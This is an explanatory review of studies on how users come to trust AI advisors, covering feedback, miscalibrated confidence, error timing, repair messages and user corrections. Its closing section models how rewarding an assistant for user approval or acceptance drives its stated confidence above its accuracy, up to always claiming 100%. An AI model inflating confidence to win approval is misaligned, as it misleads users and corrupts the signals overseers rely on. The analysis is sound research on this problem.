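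Feedback also made some people easier to mislead. In Experiment 3, the helpful advisor persuaded 67% of participants to abandon a correct answer when they had seen its four successes confirmed, compared with 38% when they hadn't. It's reasonable to rely more on an advisor with a perfect record, but that reliance made its first false claim more persuasive. Outcome feedback can therefore help users judge how reliable an advisor is without helping them tell whether its next answer is right.

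Feedback also didn't fully protect people from the unhelpful advisor. In Experiment 1, 61% switched to its answer after seeing it fail four times in a row. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance, because participants were so unsure of their original answers. An advisor that is always wrong on two-option questions is very useful, since the user can pick the other option, but most participants didn't use it that way.

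The mixed advisor is probably closest to a real assistant on hard questions. In Experiment 1, it changed people's minds 77% of the time in the first conversation but 54% in the fourth, as participants saw its mistakes. On the fifth question it persuaded 80%, and 71% when it argued for a false answer. The preregistered tests found no reliable difference between the mixed and unhelpful advisors. The helpful advisor moved participants' confidence further than the mixed one did, but did not reliably get more of them to switch answers (p = .086). With about 40 people in each group, these tests could easily have missed moderate differences.

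### Failed predictions about trust and truth

Jones and colleagues predicted that people would learn something about the advisor even without feedback. None of the four tests in Experiment 2 supported this prediction, and neither did the repeat in Experiment 3.

Jones and colleagues had reasons to expect otherwise. In Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), for example, people estimated the years of historical events with the help of advisors, and could tell good advisors from bad ones without learning the answers. Jones and colleagues suggest that numerical advice reveals more about what an advisor knows. An advisor who dates the US Constitution to 1450 clearly knows little about it, while a wrong choice between two options can look plausible, especially when it comes with a fluent argument.

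Participants without feedback noticed some of the lies. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, the advisor persuaded them 81% of the time when it argued for a true answer and 48% of the time when it argued for a false one. Participants in Experiment 2 also rated the unhelpful advisor as wrong more often than the helpful one (4.0 versus 3.0 on a seven-point scale). Yet by the fifth question they relied on both advisors equally. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be confident enough to reject a claim but not to conclude that the advisor is unreliable.

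Another prediction was that true claims would be more persuasive than false ones. In Experiment 1, the advisor succeeded slightly more often with false answers on the fifth question (82% against 76%), but the difference was not significant. A later analysis that pooled all four experiments estimated that arguing for the truth gave the AI advisor an advantage of about 17 percentage points when participants were 90% confident, but only about one point when they were 50% confident. So people were protected from false claims mainly when they already felt sure of the right answer, but 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

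Jones and colleagues also expected an advisor to become more persuasive as it built a good record. In Experiment 4, the helpful AI's success rate rose from 83% on the first question to 90% on the fifth, but the increase was not significant. They conclude that trust in AI starts high and is lost rather than gained.

The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. A success rate of 83% leaves little room to improve. The comparison was also unfair to the helpful advisor, because it always argued for the truth on the first question but only half the time on the fifth. When Jones and colleagues used a fairer baseline, its success rose from 74% to 90% (p = .041), although they hadn't planned this test in advance. In Experiment 3, people followed the helpful advisor much more with feedback than without it, which suggests that feedback increased their trust.

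### Static hints and human advisors

Overall, conversations in Experiment 3 changed 42% of participants' answers on the fifth question, compared with 17% for one-line hints. Jones and colleagues predicted that the advisor's record would also matter more in conversation, because people would have more to judge the advisor by. The preregistered test did not support this (p = .57). With feedback, a perfect record raised the odds of switching about eightfold in conversation and about fivefold for hints. Participants seem to have learned much the same thing in both cases, namely whether the source's answers tend to be right. Conversation made the advice more persuasive whatever the record was. On a secondary measure, the change in participants' confidence, the record did matter somewhat more in conversation, but the difference was barely significant.

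Experiment 4 compared AI and human advisors, using 263 decision-makers who were recruited online and all received feedback. Each discussed the questions with either GPT-5 or another participant, and the advisors were either helpful or mixed. Across all five conversations, people ended up choosing the AI advisor's answer 83% of the time and the human advisor's 65% of the time. A good record also made more difference for AI advisors. On the fifth question, 90% of people followed the helpful AI and 55% followed the mixed one. For human advisors, the figures were 51% and 45%, which did not differ significantly from each other.

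This doesn't show that people trust AI more than human experts. The human advisors were strangers who had to argue for whatever answer they were given, on questions they often didn't understand. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. Even when arguing for the correct answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI, so a bad explanation may have cancelled out the benefit of a good track record. Decision-makers weren't told which kind of advisor they had, but 94% of those talking to the AI correctly guessed that it was an AI.

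### When the stated confidence is off by ten points

The advisors in these conversations displayed no confidence score. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024; a different Li from the co-author of *Learning to Trust*) tested whether people notice when an AI's score is too high or too low. They ran two experiments with 126 people each. Participants guessed whether a photo came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco, saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, and then gave a final answer. In every group, the AI was right on 70% of the photos. Its average confidence was 60% in the underconfident group, 70% in the calibrated group and 80% in the overconfident group, with individual scores up to 15 points above or below the average.

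Participants in both experiments practised on ten photos, answered a questionnaire about the AI, and then did 30 more photos without feedback. The first experiment gave no feedback during practice either. Before practising, participants in the second experiment read whether their AI was underconfident, calibrated or overconfident. They also received feedback after each practice photo and saw the AI's overall accuracy at the end of practice.

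Without this help, only 29% of people with the underconfident AI and 26% of people with the overconfident AI identified the problem, slightly fewer than would be expected from random guessing among the three possible descriptions. About two thirds of each group thought the AI's confidence was about right, not far from the 76% who thought so in the group where it was. Most people seem to have assumed that the percentages were accurate, and the ten practice photos gave them little reason to change their minds.

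Participants' decisions followed the stated confidence. The table shows the share of disagreements in which participants adopted the AI's answer and how many percentage points their accuracy rose after they saw its advice. "With help" refers to the second experiment.

| AI's average confidence | Adopted, no help | Adopted, with help | Accuracy gain, no help | Accuracy gain, with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
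| 60% (underconfident) | 40% | 45% | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 59% | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| 80% (overconfident) | 70% | 46% | 7.2 | 8.0 |

All three AIs were equally accurate, but the calibrated one improved people's accuracy by about five points more than the overconfident or underconfident one did. People followed too much of the overconfident AI's bad advice and rejected too much of the underconfident AI's good advice.

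The help in the second experiment made people much better at naming the problem, with 76% recognising the underconfident AI and 74% the overconfident one. They had read the answer on the screen, but about a quarter still did not give it. Ten outcomes alone could not have revealed much, because an AI that is right 80% of the time would still get seven or fewer out of ten right about a third of the time.

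Telling people about the miscalibration did not significantly improve their results. They became much less willing to follow the overconfident AI and adopted its advice less often than the calibrated AI's, although the two were equally accurate. They avoided some bad advice but also rejected more good advice, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The information barely changed how people used the underconfident AI. They had just read that it was more accurate than its stated confidence suggested, yet they trusted its predictions less than people who had not been told this (4.4 against 5.0 on the trust scale). They appear to have treated miscalibration as a general defect rather than as something they could correct for. In contrast, Li and Steyvers' participants, who saw 50 outcomes and received no warning, learned to trust an underconfident AI more.

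The warning itself may have contributed. It gave the example of an overconfident AI that claims 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, while the real gap was only 10. Someone who took the example literally would have discounted the AI's confidence too much. Li and colleagues gave everyone in the second experiment both the warning and the outcome feedback, so they cannot say how much each contributed to the effect.

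According to the abstract of the first version of the paper (Li, Yang and Lee, 2024), recognising the misalignment led people to reject the AI's suggestions and perform worse. The later revision more cautiously describes the help as a "double-edged sword" that reduced one kind of mistake with the overconfident AI and increased another, with no significant change in accuracy. In both versions, people with a miscalibrated AI did worse than people with a calibrated one, even after receiving the help. The first version describes one experiment with 252 people, while the revision describes two successive experiments. If the groups with and without help took part at different times, comparisons between them are weaker than comparisons within each experiment.

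Both versions also report how often people accepted bad advice and rejected good advice, but these figures are hard to interpret. The first version defines the rates as the share of wrong advice that people accepted when their own answer had been right, and the share of right advice that they rejected when their own answer had been wrong. For the calibrated AI without help, the rates are 28% and 73%, which would mean that people adopted just over a quarter of the advice in both kinds of disagreement. That is inconsistent with the overall adoption rate of 57%, so the adoption rates and accuracy gains are safer to rely on.

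### High and low confidence on logic puzzles

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like a much larger harm from miscalibration. In the study, 184 people attempted 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. They answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their minds. The AI was right on half of the puzzles, while people in a pilot study got about 26% right without help. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles where the AI's confidence was "calibrated" and by only 2 points where it was "miscalibrated".

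Participants in the experiment apparently never saw the solutions. In the described procedure, they give a final answer, rate the AI's usefulness, and go straight to the next puzzle, but Fregosi and colleagues don't explicitly say that they withheld the solutions.

They also use "calibrated" unusually, calling an answer calibrated if the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated if it was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence. Of the 20 puzzles, eight had calibrated answers, seven had miscalibrated answers, and five had answers with medium confidence. Every participant saw all 20 from the same AI. By this standard, an AI whose "90%" answers are right exactly 90% of the time is miscalibrated on a tenth of those answers. The 20-point and 2-point gains therefore come from different puzzles, and we can't infer from them what would happen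 if a developer improved a system's calibration.

The result mostly follows from people's tendency to accept confident advice and ignore unconfident advice, which helps when confidence matches correctness and hurts otherwise. Fregosi and colleagues' measure of how readily people accept wrong advice was 0.46 for both miscalibrated and high-confidence advice, and 0.14 for both calibrated and low-confidence advice. The figures match because wrong advice is, by definition, miscalibrated when given with high confidence and calibrated when given with low confidence. Low confidence had an even stronger effect on good advice. When participants had been wrong and the AI offered the right answer with low confidence, most kept their wrong answer.

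Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people may have sensed the miscalibration anyway, because they rated the AI as slightly more useful on calibrated puzzles (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). This is weak evidence. The confidence label affected these ratings much more (2.48 for high confidence and 1.87 for low), so the difference could reflect how many high-confidence answers were in each set. Some of the difference could also come from the puzzles themselves, because everyone saw them in the same order with the same advice.

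### Why some users learn and others do not

People learned to handle an overconfident AI within 50 trials in one experiment but failed to notice overconfidence in another. The experiments gave participants very different amounts of information, which may explain the different results.

| Experiment | Outcome feedback | Answers to learn from | What there was to learn | Users' own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
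| Li and Steyvers | After every answer | 50 | Confidence that clearly separated right answers from wrong ones | No better than guessing |
| Jones and colleagues | Every answer or none | 4 | An advisor that was always right or always wrong | About 50% (two options) |
| Li and colleagues, no help | None | 10, then 30 more | Confidence 10 points too high or too low | About 65% (three options) |
| Fregosi and colleagues | Apparently none | 20 | High or low confidence that was misleading on 7 puzzles | About 26% (five options) |

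Feedback matters most. In Experiment 3, Jones and colleagues changed only the feedback, and people who saw four outcomes learned while people who saw none did not. The number of trials can't explain that difference. Neither can the size of the distortion, since the unhelpful advisor was as bad as possible.

People who get feedback need more outcomes to detect a small distortion than a large one. If an AI is right 80% of the time, the chance of four errors in a row is only about one in 600, so four straight errors are enough to make someone seriously doubt that figure. Telling 70% accuracy from 80% fairly reliably takes around 140 outcomes, so most people probably wouldn't have detected a 10-point error even if Li and colleagues had given feedback on all 40 photos.

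Without feedback, users can compare the AI's answers with their own. How much they can learn from this depends on how much they know. Suppose the user is right with probability $u$, the AI with probability $a$, and each question has $k$ options. If their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, the chance that they agree is:

$$P(\text{agree}) = u\,a + \frac{(1-u)(1-a)}{k-1}$$

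If a user is right on 65% of three-option questions, as in the photo task, raising the AI's accuracy from 70% to 80% would raise their agreement with it from 51% to 56%. That is about one more agreement in every 20 photos, too small a change to notice. In the logic puzzles, the same improvement would change agreement by less than one percentage point. A user who is right on half of a set of two-option questions has a 50% chance of agreeing with the AI, however accurate it is.

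Jones and colleagues' participants couldn't judge an advisor's accuracy from how often it agreed with them. They had answered half of the discussed questions correctly, and every advisor agreed with them exactly half of the time. Jones and colleagues designed the experiments this way because earlier research had found that people trust advisors who confidently agree with them, and they wanted to rule out that effect. The experiments therefore don't show that learning without feedback is impossible for everyone. An expert who is right on 90% of two-option questions would see agreement rise by 8 percentage points for every 10-point improvement in the AI's accuracy, so they could learn a good deal by comparing answers. The better supported claim is that users need some information about correctness, and that people who know little about the subject usually need outcome feedback.

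Real users might get less from their own knowledge than this calculation suggests. Someone who shares the AI's misconceptions will agree with it when both are wrong, and may count that as a success. Participants in all three newer studies also committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, whereas a user who asks a chatbot first may never form an independent opinion. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found in a randomized experiment that people's confidence in themselves moved toward the AI's confidence, so people may feel surer of their own judgment because the AI sounds sure.

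### Which everyday uses provide feedback

Some uses provide outcome feedback quickly, usually within minutes or hours. For example, suggested code crashes, someone following instructions for changing a phone setting can't find the menu, or a traveller finds that a museum is closed on Mondays when the assistant said it was open. In these cases, there is little doubt that the assistant made the mistake.

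Even here the feedback is incomplete, because some errors are much easier to see than others. A spreadsheet formula that returns an error message gets corrected, but one that leaves out the last row may go unnoticed for months. Users can therefore learn how often the assistant's code runs but greatly overestimate how often it is right.

Jones and colleagues argue that users rarely get prompt and clear feedback on whether the AI was right. People mostly ask about things they don't already know. Financial, dietary and career advice may take months or years to prove right or wrong. A job application can fail for many reasons unrelated to the assistant's edits to the cover letter, and business decisions can also fail for reasons unrelated to the assistant's help. Historical, interpersonal and political questions may never get a definite answer. Jones and colleagues are reasoning from how people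 use AI and did not measure how often feedback is available, but I know of no reason to doubt their argument for the examples they give.

Jones and colleagues either showed participants the correct answer immediately or gave them no feedback. Most real situations fall somewhere in between. A user might hear a doubtful remark from a colleague, find a conflicting web page, or learn the truth weeks later. The researchers suggest studying these indirect signals in future research.

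In everyday use, feedback also depends on whether the user follows the advice. In the experiments, people who rejected the AI's advice still found out whether it had been right. A taxpayer who ignores a suggestion to claim a deduction will probably never learn that they were entitled to it. People who rely on an assistant too much will run into some of its mistakes, but those who have stopped using it have few chances to discover that it was better than they thought.

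Biswas and colleagues found that beliefs about an AI carry over between tasks, so feedback on one kind of question can also affect how much people rely on the AI for another. For example, a programmer who has watched an assistant fix bugs all week might trust its answer about whether two medicines are safe to take together, even though the bug fixes are little evidence of medical knowledge and the programmer may have no quick way to check the answer.

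## How errors, and correcting them, change trust over time

Outcome feedback helps users learn how reliable an AI is, but it also shows them its worst mistakes. A few of these can affect how people use the system long after it has returned to normal. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) measured this effect with a betting game.

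### A run of confidently wrong answers

Each participant saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and stated confidence. They judged whether the answer was right and bet up to 10 cents on that judgment. They then learned whether they were correct, and won or lost the amount they had bet. The questions had fictional premises, because participants in an earlier version with real questions had looked up the answers.

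The AI's normal answers were right 70% of the time. Its confidence was between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong, so any normal answer with confidence above 55% was right. Dhuliawala and colleagues call these answers calibrated, but only in the loose sense that confidence tended to be higher when the AI was right. The published distributions imply an expected calibration error of about 27 points. A control group of 39 people saw only normal answers. Another 30 people saw ten normal answers, then five wrong ones stated with 70% to 100% confidence, then 45 normal ones.

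The control group bet 7 cents on average, and the group that saw five bad answers bet 5 cents. Comparing each person's bets before and after the five bad answers gave a drop of 1.4 cents. Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the length of the run of bad answers. The table shows average bets and the share of correct judgments soon after the run (up to the 40th answer) and later.

| Confidently wrong answers | Bet, soon after | Correct, soon after | Bet, later | Correct, later |
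|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 92% | 6.8¢ | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 87% | 6.4¢ | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 84% | 5.9¢ | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 86% | 5.3¢ | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 80% | 5.5¢ | 86% |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 72% | 5.8¢ | 84% |

One bad answer had no clear effect on bets, and runs longer than five lowered bets no more than a run of five did. After the longer runs, people gradually got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they hardly raised their bets. This caution cost them money, because someone whose judgments are right 90% of the time gains 0.8 cents on average for each cent staked, and so would earn the most by betting the full 10 cents every time. After a run of five, participants earned 4.0 cents per answer, compared with 5.2 in the control group.

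The bets are an imperfect measure of trust in the AI, because participants were betting on their own judgment and could stake 10 cents that the AI was wrong. A lower bet shows that someone is less sure of their judgment about the AI, not that they think it is less accurate. Habit may also have affected the bets, since the best predictor of a person's next bet was their average bet so far, ahead of the AI's stated confidence.

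Participants may have been right to stay cautious. Based on the published distributions, someone in the five-error group would have seen about three answers stated at 70% or more in the first ten trials, all of them right, then five in a row that were wrong, and about twelve more that were right by the end. Counted equally, such answers were 34% accurate just after the run of errors, 65% by the 40th answer and 74% by the 60th. A user who gave all their experience equal weight therefore had reason to doubt confident answers throughout. A user with a constant learning rate of 0.2 would have closed over 90% of the gap by the end. Learning faster from errors than from successes could explain a quick loss of trust, but at such rates it could not explain a loss that lasted for 45 answers.

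People also came to trust the AI less on types of question where it had not been confidently wrong. In another experiment, 62 people saw both trivia and maths questions, and the AI was confidently wrong on only one of the two types. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on that type and by 0.53 cents on the other. Biswas and colleagues found a similar carry-over between tasks in people's stated beliefs.

Low confidence in right answers harmed people's betting less than high confidence in wrong answers did, but it lowered their earnings almost as much. People who saw five right answers stated with only 10% to 40% confidence later earned 4.2 cents per answer.

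### When an error comes and how bad it is

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, studied how a single mistake by an AI affects trust. Their 364 participants imagined they were either military operators or social media moderators and checked an AI's labels for 14 images, learning the correct label after each one. The AI mislabeled the first image, the last image, one at a random point or none. Every mistake was a false alarm about something harmless, and another 117 people had rated how severe each possible mistake would be. The two settings, two levels of severity and four timings made 16 groups of about 23 people. Everyone rated their trust once, at the end, on a five-point scale.

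| Type of mistake | On the first image | At a random point | On the last image | No mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2.98 | 3.05 | 2.72 | 3.40 |
| Minor | 3.24 | 3.27 | 3.30 | 3.26 |

A severe mistake on the last image lowered trust by 0.68 points compared with the matching group that saw no mistake. Minor mistakes made almost no difference, whenever they occurred. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

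These averages are fairly noisy. The two groups in the last column saw no mistakes, yet they differ by 0.14 points. When Freel and colleagues left those groups out, the evidence that timing matters more for severe mistakes weakened (p = .08). Participants may also have responded partly to how the experiment described the mistakes, since the sample feedback in the appendix describes an error as "very minor".

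Prediction-error learning with a constant learning rate could roughly explain why a late mistake has a stronger effect, because it gives recent outcomes the most weight. However, this simple rule weights all errors equally, so it also predicts a drop in trust after a minor mistake on the last image. To fit these results, the rule would have to give severe errors more weight than minor ones.

Freel and colleagues conclude that people were much less forgiving of late, severe mistakes in the military setting than in the social media setting. Compared with no mistake, trust after such a mistake was 0.85 points lower in the military setting, which was significant, and 0.55 points lower in the social media setting, which was not. But the study doesn't show that the two settings differ, because a test of whether the setting changed the combined effect of timing and severity found no significant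 effect (p = .58).

The paper also warns that a system could inflate trust by ending each session with its safest answers. The experiment did not test this, and only repeated sessions would show whether the effect lasts. Because participants rated their trust immediately after the last image, nobody knows whether ten more correct labels would have restored it.

### Visible errors and trust on unfamiliar questions

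In both of these experiments, participants found out about every error. Real users often notice only errors on subjects they know, and have to decide from those how far to trust the AI on everything else. *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024) separated the two kinds of question by showing 300 people a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar images. Half the participants saw shapes, such as circles and invented figures, and half saw animals, such as cats and markhors. A simulated AI named each image, and participants said whether they agreed. They received no outcome feedback, but could recognise errors on familiar images without it. They judged the AI correctly on 99.7% of the familiar shapes and about half of the unfamiliar ones.

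The AI was right on 80% of the images in the first block of ten, 20% in the second and 80% in the third. Participants had about 1.6 times the odds of agreeing with it on an unfamiliar image if it had just named a familiar one correctly. Some of this difference probably reflects the AI's record over the whole block, because its previous answer was much more likely to be right in the first and third blocks, and the analysis did not separate the two influences.

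This strategy can work only if the AI's accuracy on familiar questions predicts its accuracy on unfamiliar ones. Even in this experiment, where the two apparently rose and fell together, the strategy did not help participants much. They were right about 50% of the time on unfamiliar images, whereas always agreeing with the AI would have made them right about 60% of the time if it was equally accurate on both kinds.

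Participants' reported trust fell by about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale after the block in which the AI was less accurate. Before the last block, four groups each saw a different message from the AI: an apology, a denial of responsibility, a promise to do better, or an announcement that its model had been updated. A fifth group saw no message. The AI's accuracy then recovered to 80% for everyone, but trust recovered only partly in the group that saw no message.

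The announced update worked best. It left trust about 0.7 points higher than no message did, an effect about as large as that of the fall in accuracy from 80% to 20%. People who read the announcement ended up trusting the AI more than they had at the start, although its accuracy had only returned to the original level. Denial worked worst, and some participants found it deceptive. The apology produced more trust than the denial, but Pareek and colleagues report no significant advantage over sending no message.

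The AI really did improve after the update message, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an announced update changes nothing. Pareek and colleagues also report the messages' effects only on the trust questionnaire, so people may have felt better about the updated AI without following its answers more often.

### Asking users to correct the AI

AI developers may want users to correct errors as well as notice them. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reports three experiments on whether correcting a system affects what users think of it.

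In the first, 107 people checked three rounds of 30 images in which a simulated system had drawn boxes around human faces. The system was right on 80% of the images in every round. Some participants only marked each image as right or wrong, while others also deleted bad boxes and drew missing ones. The system never changed, but some participants in each group heard that it would learn from their responses between rounds, and a 45-second pause for "updating" made this more believable.

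According to the abstract, making corrections lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, but the detailed results are weaker. The difference in perceived accuracy fell just short of significance, and trust ratings did not differ significantly. The only significant difference was that people who corrected the boxes were more likely to think the system had got worse over time.

Honeycutt and colleagues had found both effects in an earlier study, which is better evidence for them than the new experiment. The new experiment reused the earlier data for two of its four groups, so it is not an independent replication. In the earlier study, whether the system's accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same had no significant effect on what people thought of it.

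Telling people that the system was learning made no detectable difference either. Some may not have believed it, since average agreement that the system used their feedback correctly was only 4.7 out of 7. The result also provides little evidence about systems that really do improve from corrections, such as those in the training experiments discussed later.

The other two experiments, one with 144 online workers and the other with 94 students, used text. A simple classifier labelled passages from textbooks as history or computer science and listed the five words that had influenced it most. One group of participants reviewed the output without being told that their review would affect the system. A second group corrected the label and rated the words, and a third did the same but also chose a better list of words. The system's accuracy again stayed at 80%. Neither experiment found that making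 corrections affected trust or perceived accuracy.

Perceived accuracy nevertheless changed in all three experiments. With images, participants thought the system was less accurate in the third round than in the first, but with text they thought it was more accurate. The increase was largest among the online workers, who all saw the passages in the same order. It was smaller but still clear among the students, for whom Honeycutt and colleagues varied the order.

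### Trust that rises without outcome feedback

Trust also rose in an experiment where participants had no answer key. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *Authorship Drift*, asked 302 people to write an argumentative essay of at least 300 words with help from GPT-4.1. Before each prompt, participants rated how much they trusted the model to support them and how confident they were that they could finish alone. Participants' trust generally rose from turn to turn, while their confidence in their own ability fell.

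Users can't check an essay against a printed source, as they can a deadline, and they may mistake a fluent but weak argument for help. But their trust may also have grown for good reasons, such as learning to write better prompts or seeing their draft improve. The question was about support with the task, which is broader than whether the model's statements were true.

The later ratings may also come from more trusting people. Anyone who stopped trusting the model could finish the essay without it, and would then give only one more rating, at the end of the task. The rise therefore applies to people who keep using a model, and may overstate how much trust grows among everyone who tries one.

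### Why trust moves in different directions

Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people remember errors better when they have spent time fixing them. This could explain why people who redrew boxes thought worse of the system than people who only marked images as wrong. Both groups had to notice the same errors and differed mainly in how much time and effort they spent on them. But the experiments did not test how many errors participants remembered. A further experiment could test whether the effort or the attention to errors matters by adding a group that does equally laborious work on correct images.

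Memory for errors could also explain why participants stayed cautious in the betting game, where each confidently wrong answer probably cost them money. But it cannot explain why perceived accuracy rose in the text experiments, which had the same error rate as the image experiment and in which some participants also corrected mistakes.

Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that subjectivity may explain this difference. A face is either in the box or not, so a correction only repairs a mistake. But people may disagree about which five words best show that a passage is about history, so changing the list might feel like teaching the system to think as they do, which could make users more forgiving.

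The experiments give this idea only weak support. The labels were objective, since every passage came from either a history or a computer science textbook. Perceived accuracy also rose among participants who did not expect their responses to change the system, so a feeling of teaching it can't be the whole explanation. The tasks also differed in other ways. The text classifier showed the words behind its decisions, which may have made its errors easier to understand, while a missed face has no obvious explanation. A better test would use the same images for both groups, asking one to fix the boxes and the other to choose the parts of the picture that mattered most.

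The studies probably disagree partly because they measured different things. Honeycutt and colleagues asked participants to estimate the system's accuracy and rate their agreement with three statements, one of which was about how easy the system was to follow. Their participants never had to rely on the system. Dhuliawala and colleagues observed bets, and Park and colleagues asked about support. A user could reasonably find an assistant more helpful over an afternoon of writing while becoming less willing to bet that its facts are right.

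Even within one study, different measures of trust can give different results. After nine confidently wrong answers, participants' judgments became much more accurate, but their bets barely changed. Whether a researcher would report a substantial recovery or almost none therefore depends on which measure they used.

### How measurement can change trust

A developer who asks users for corrections may therefore change the trust it is trying to measure. Suppose the tax assistant is right on 80% of deadlines, and its developer starts asking users to fix the wrong ones. If fixing errors makes them more memorable, users may report less trust and check more answers, even though accuracy hasn't changed. The developer could mistake this for a decline in quality. The effect in the face experiment was small and uncertain, but it could still matter when a developer compares two versions of an assistant,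 because the difference between them may also be small.

A developer could test whether writing corrections changes users' trust by asking a randomly chosen group for corrections and comparing that group's reliance on the assistant with everyone else's. Comparing users who choose to send corrections with those who don't would not isolate this effect. People who send corrections have noticed errors, so they would probably trust the assistant less even if writing the corrections had no effect on them.

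Questions about trust can have a similar effect. In the essay experiment, 19.2% of participants said that rating themselves at every turn had distracted them or made them more mindful of their choices. Park and colleagues had no group that wrote without the ratings, so they could not measure how much the ratings changed the trust people reported. Researchers can avoid asking questions by observing whether users follow or check an answer, but this does not show why users made that choice.

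## What a system learns from correctness, user verdicts and acceptance

Suppose a developer trains an assistant to adjust its stated confidence, using an answer key, users' verdicts or users' acceptances as the reward. The assistant answers one kind of question correctly 60% of the time ($p = 0.60$), and training can move its stated confidence $q$ anywhere between 0 and 1. A calibrated assistant would state 60%. The numbers below are invented unless they come from a named study.

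### Rewarding correctness

Suppose the developer has an answer key. Let $y$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let the reward be $-(q-y)^2$. This is the negative of the Brier score, a standard penalty for probability forecasts. An answer stated at 90% costs 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. The expected reward is

$$-p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = -p(1-p) - (q-p)^2$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on $q$, and the second is zero only when $q = p$. The assistant therefore does best by stating 60%, which gives an average reward of −0.24, compared with −0.33 for stating 90%. The reward is a proper scoring rule, meaning its expected value is highest when the system states the true probability.

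### Rewarding agreement with users' verdicts

Without an answer key, the developer might use thumbs-up and thumbs-down instead. Let $v$ be 1 for approval and 0 for disapproval, and put $v$ in place of $y$. If users approve 95% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, the overall approval rate is

$$0.60 \times 0.95 + 0.40 \times 0.50 = 0.77$$

The algebra is the same as before, so $q$ settles at 0.77. The scoring rule still works, but it now rewards the assistant for predicting approval, so the assistant overestimates its chance of being right by 17 points.

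A developer who knew both approval rates could correct the distortion, since (0.77 − 0.50)/(0.95 − 0.50) = 0.60. The developer would have to estimate those rates by checking a sample of answers, and the correction would work only while the rates stayed the same. If approval of wrong answers later rose from 50% to 60%, the same correction would give 69% instead of 60%. If users approved right and wrong answers equally often, the denominator would be zero and their verdicts would contain no information about accuracy.

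The rates are unlikely to stay put if users are more inclined to believe confident answers. Fregosi and colleagues found that people accepted wrong advice much more readily when it came with high confidence. Suppose approval of wrong answers is $0.2 + 0.6q$, which is still 50% when the assistant states 50%. The overall approval rate becomes

$$0.60 \times 0.95 + 0.40\,(0.2 + 0.6q) = 0.65 + 0.24q$$

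Now suppose the assistant moves its confidence $q$ a small step towards each verdict. At 60% confidence, users approve 79% of answers, so $q$ rises. At 79% confidence, they approve 84%, so $q$ keeps rising until it settles at about 0.86, where $q = 0.65 + 0.24q$. At that level, users approve 71% of the wrong answers, partly because the assistant expresses high confidence in them.

The loop is hard to spot from the verdicts alone. Users approve 86% of the answers that the assistant gives with 86% confidence, so a chart of confidence against approval would show perfect calibration.

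Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the general theory in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts, as when a bank expects a borrower to default, charges a higher interest rate and so makes default more likely. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the outcomes it produces would leave it unchanged. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) similarly describes a stable model as one whose optimality cannot be refuted using the data that results from its predictions. The 86% assistant is stable in this sense, but its answers remain 60% accurate because its confidence changes only the user's verdict, whereas the bank's prediction affects the default itself.

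A different confidence level can earn a higher reward than the stable one. The incremental update treats each verdict as given and moves $q$ towards it, which leads to 86% and an expected Brier reward of −0.124. Under the same reward, a system that tries different levels of confidence and compares the results can discover that its confidence affects the verdicts. This leads it to 100%, where users approve 89% of answers and the reward is −0.11, the best available.

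Perdomo and colleagues show the same difference between the stable point and the optimum with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) adds an example in which the stable point is arbitrarily worse than the optimum. That is usually a reason to look for the optimum, but the assistant's optimum is worse for users, because the assistant reaches it by making their approval more predictable.

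### Rewarding acceptance

The simplest reward is 1 when the user accepts an answer and 0 otherwise. If the chance of acceptance is $0.2 + 0.7q$, where $q$ is the stated confidence, the expected reward is also $0.2 + 0.7q$. This doesn't depend on $p$, the chance that the answer is correct, so the system maximizes its reward by always stating 100%.

An assistant rewarded for acceptance can still do best by always stating 100% confidence, even when users check its answers. Users may accept right answers much more often than wrong ones, but 100% still gets the most acceptances if higher confidence raises acceptance of both. Checking discourages overconfidence only if stating higher confidence loses more acceptances on wrong answers than it gains on right ones.

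The table compares the three rewards for three levels of true accuracy, using the same approval rates as before.

| True accuracy | Correctness | Verdicts, fixed approval rates | Verdicts, approval rises with confidence | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 64% | 73% | 100% |
| 60% | 60% | 77% | 86% | 100% |
| 90% | 90% | 91% | 93% | 100% |

User verdicts still put the three cases in the right order, so they are somewhat useful for ranking answers. But they inflate confidence most where accuracy is lowest, because users have the most wrong answers to approve there.

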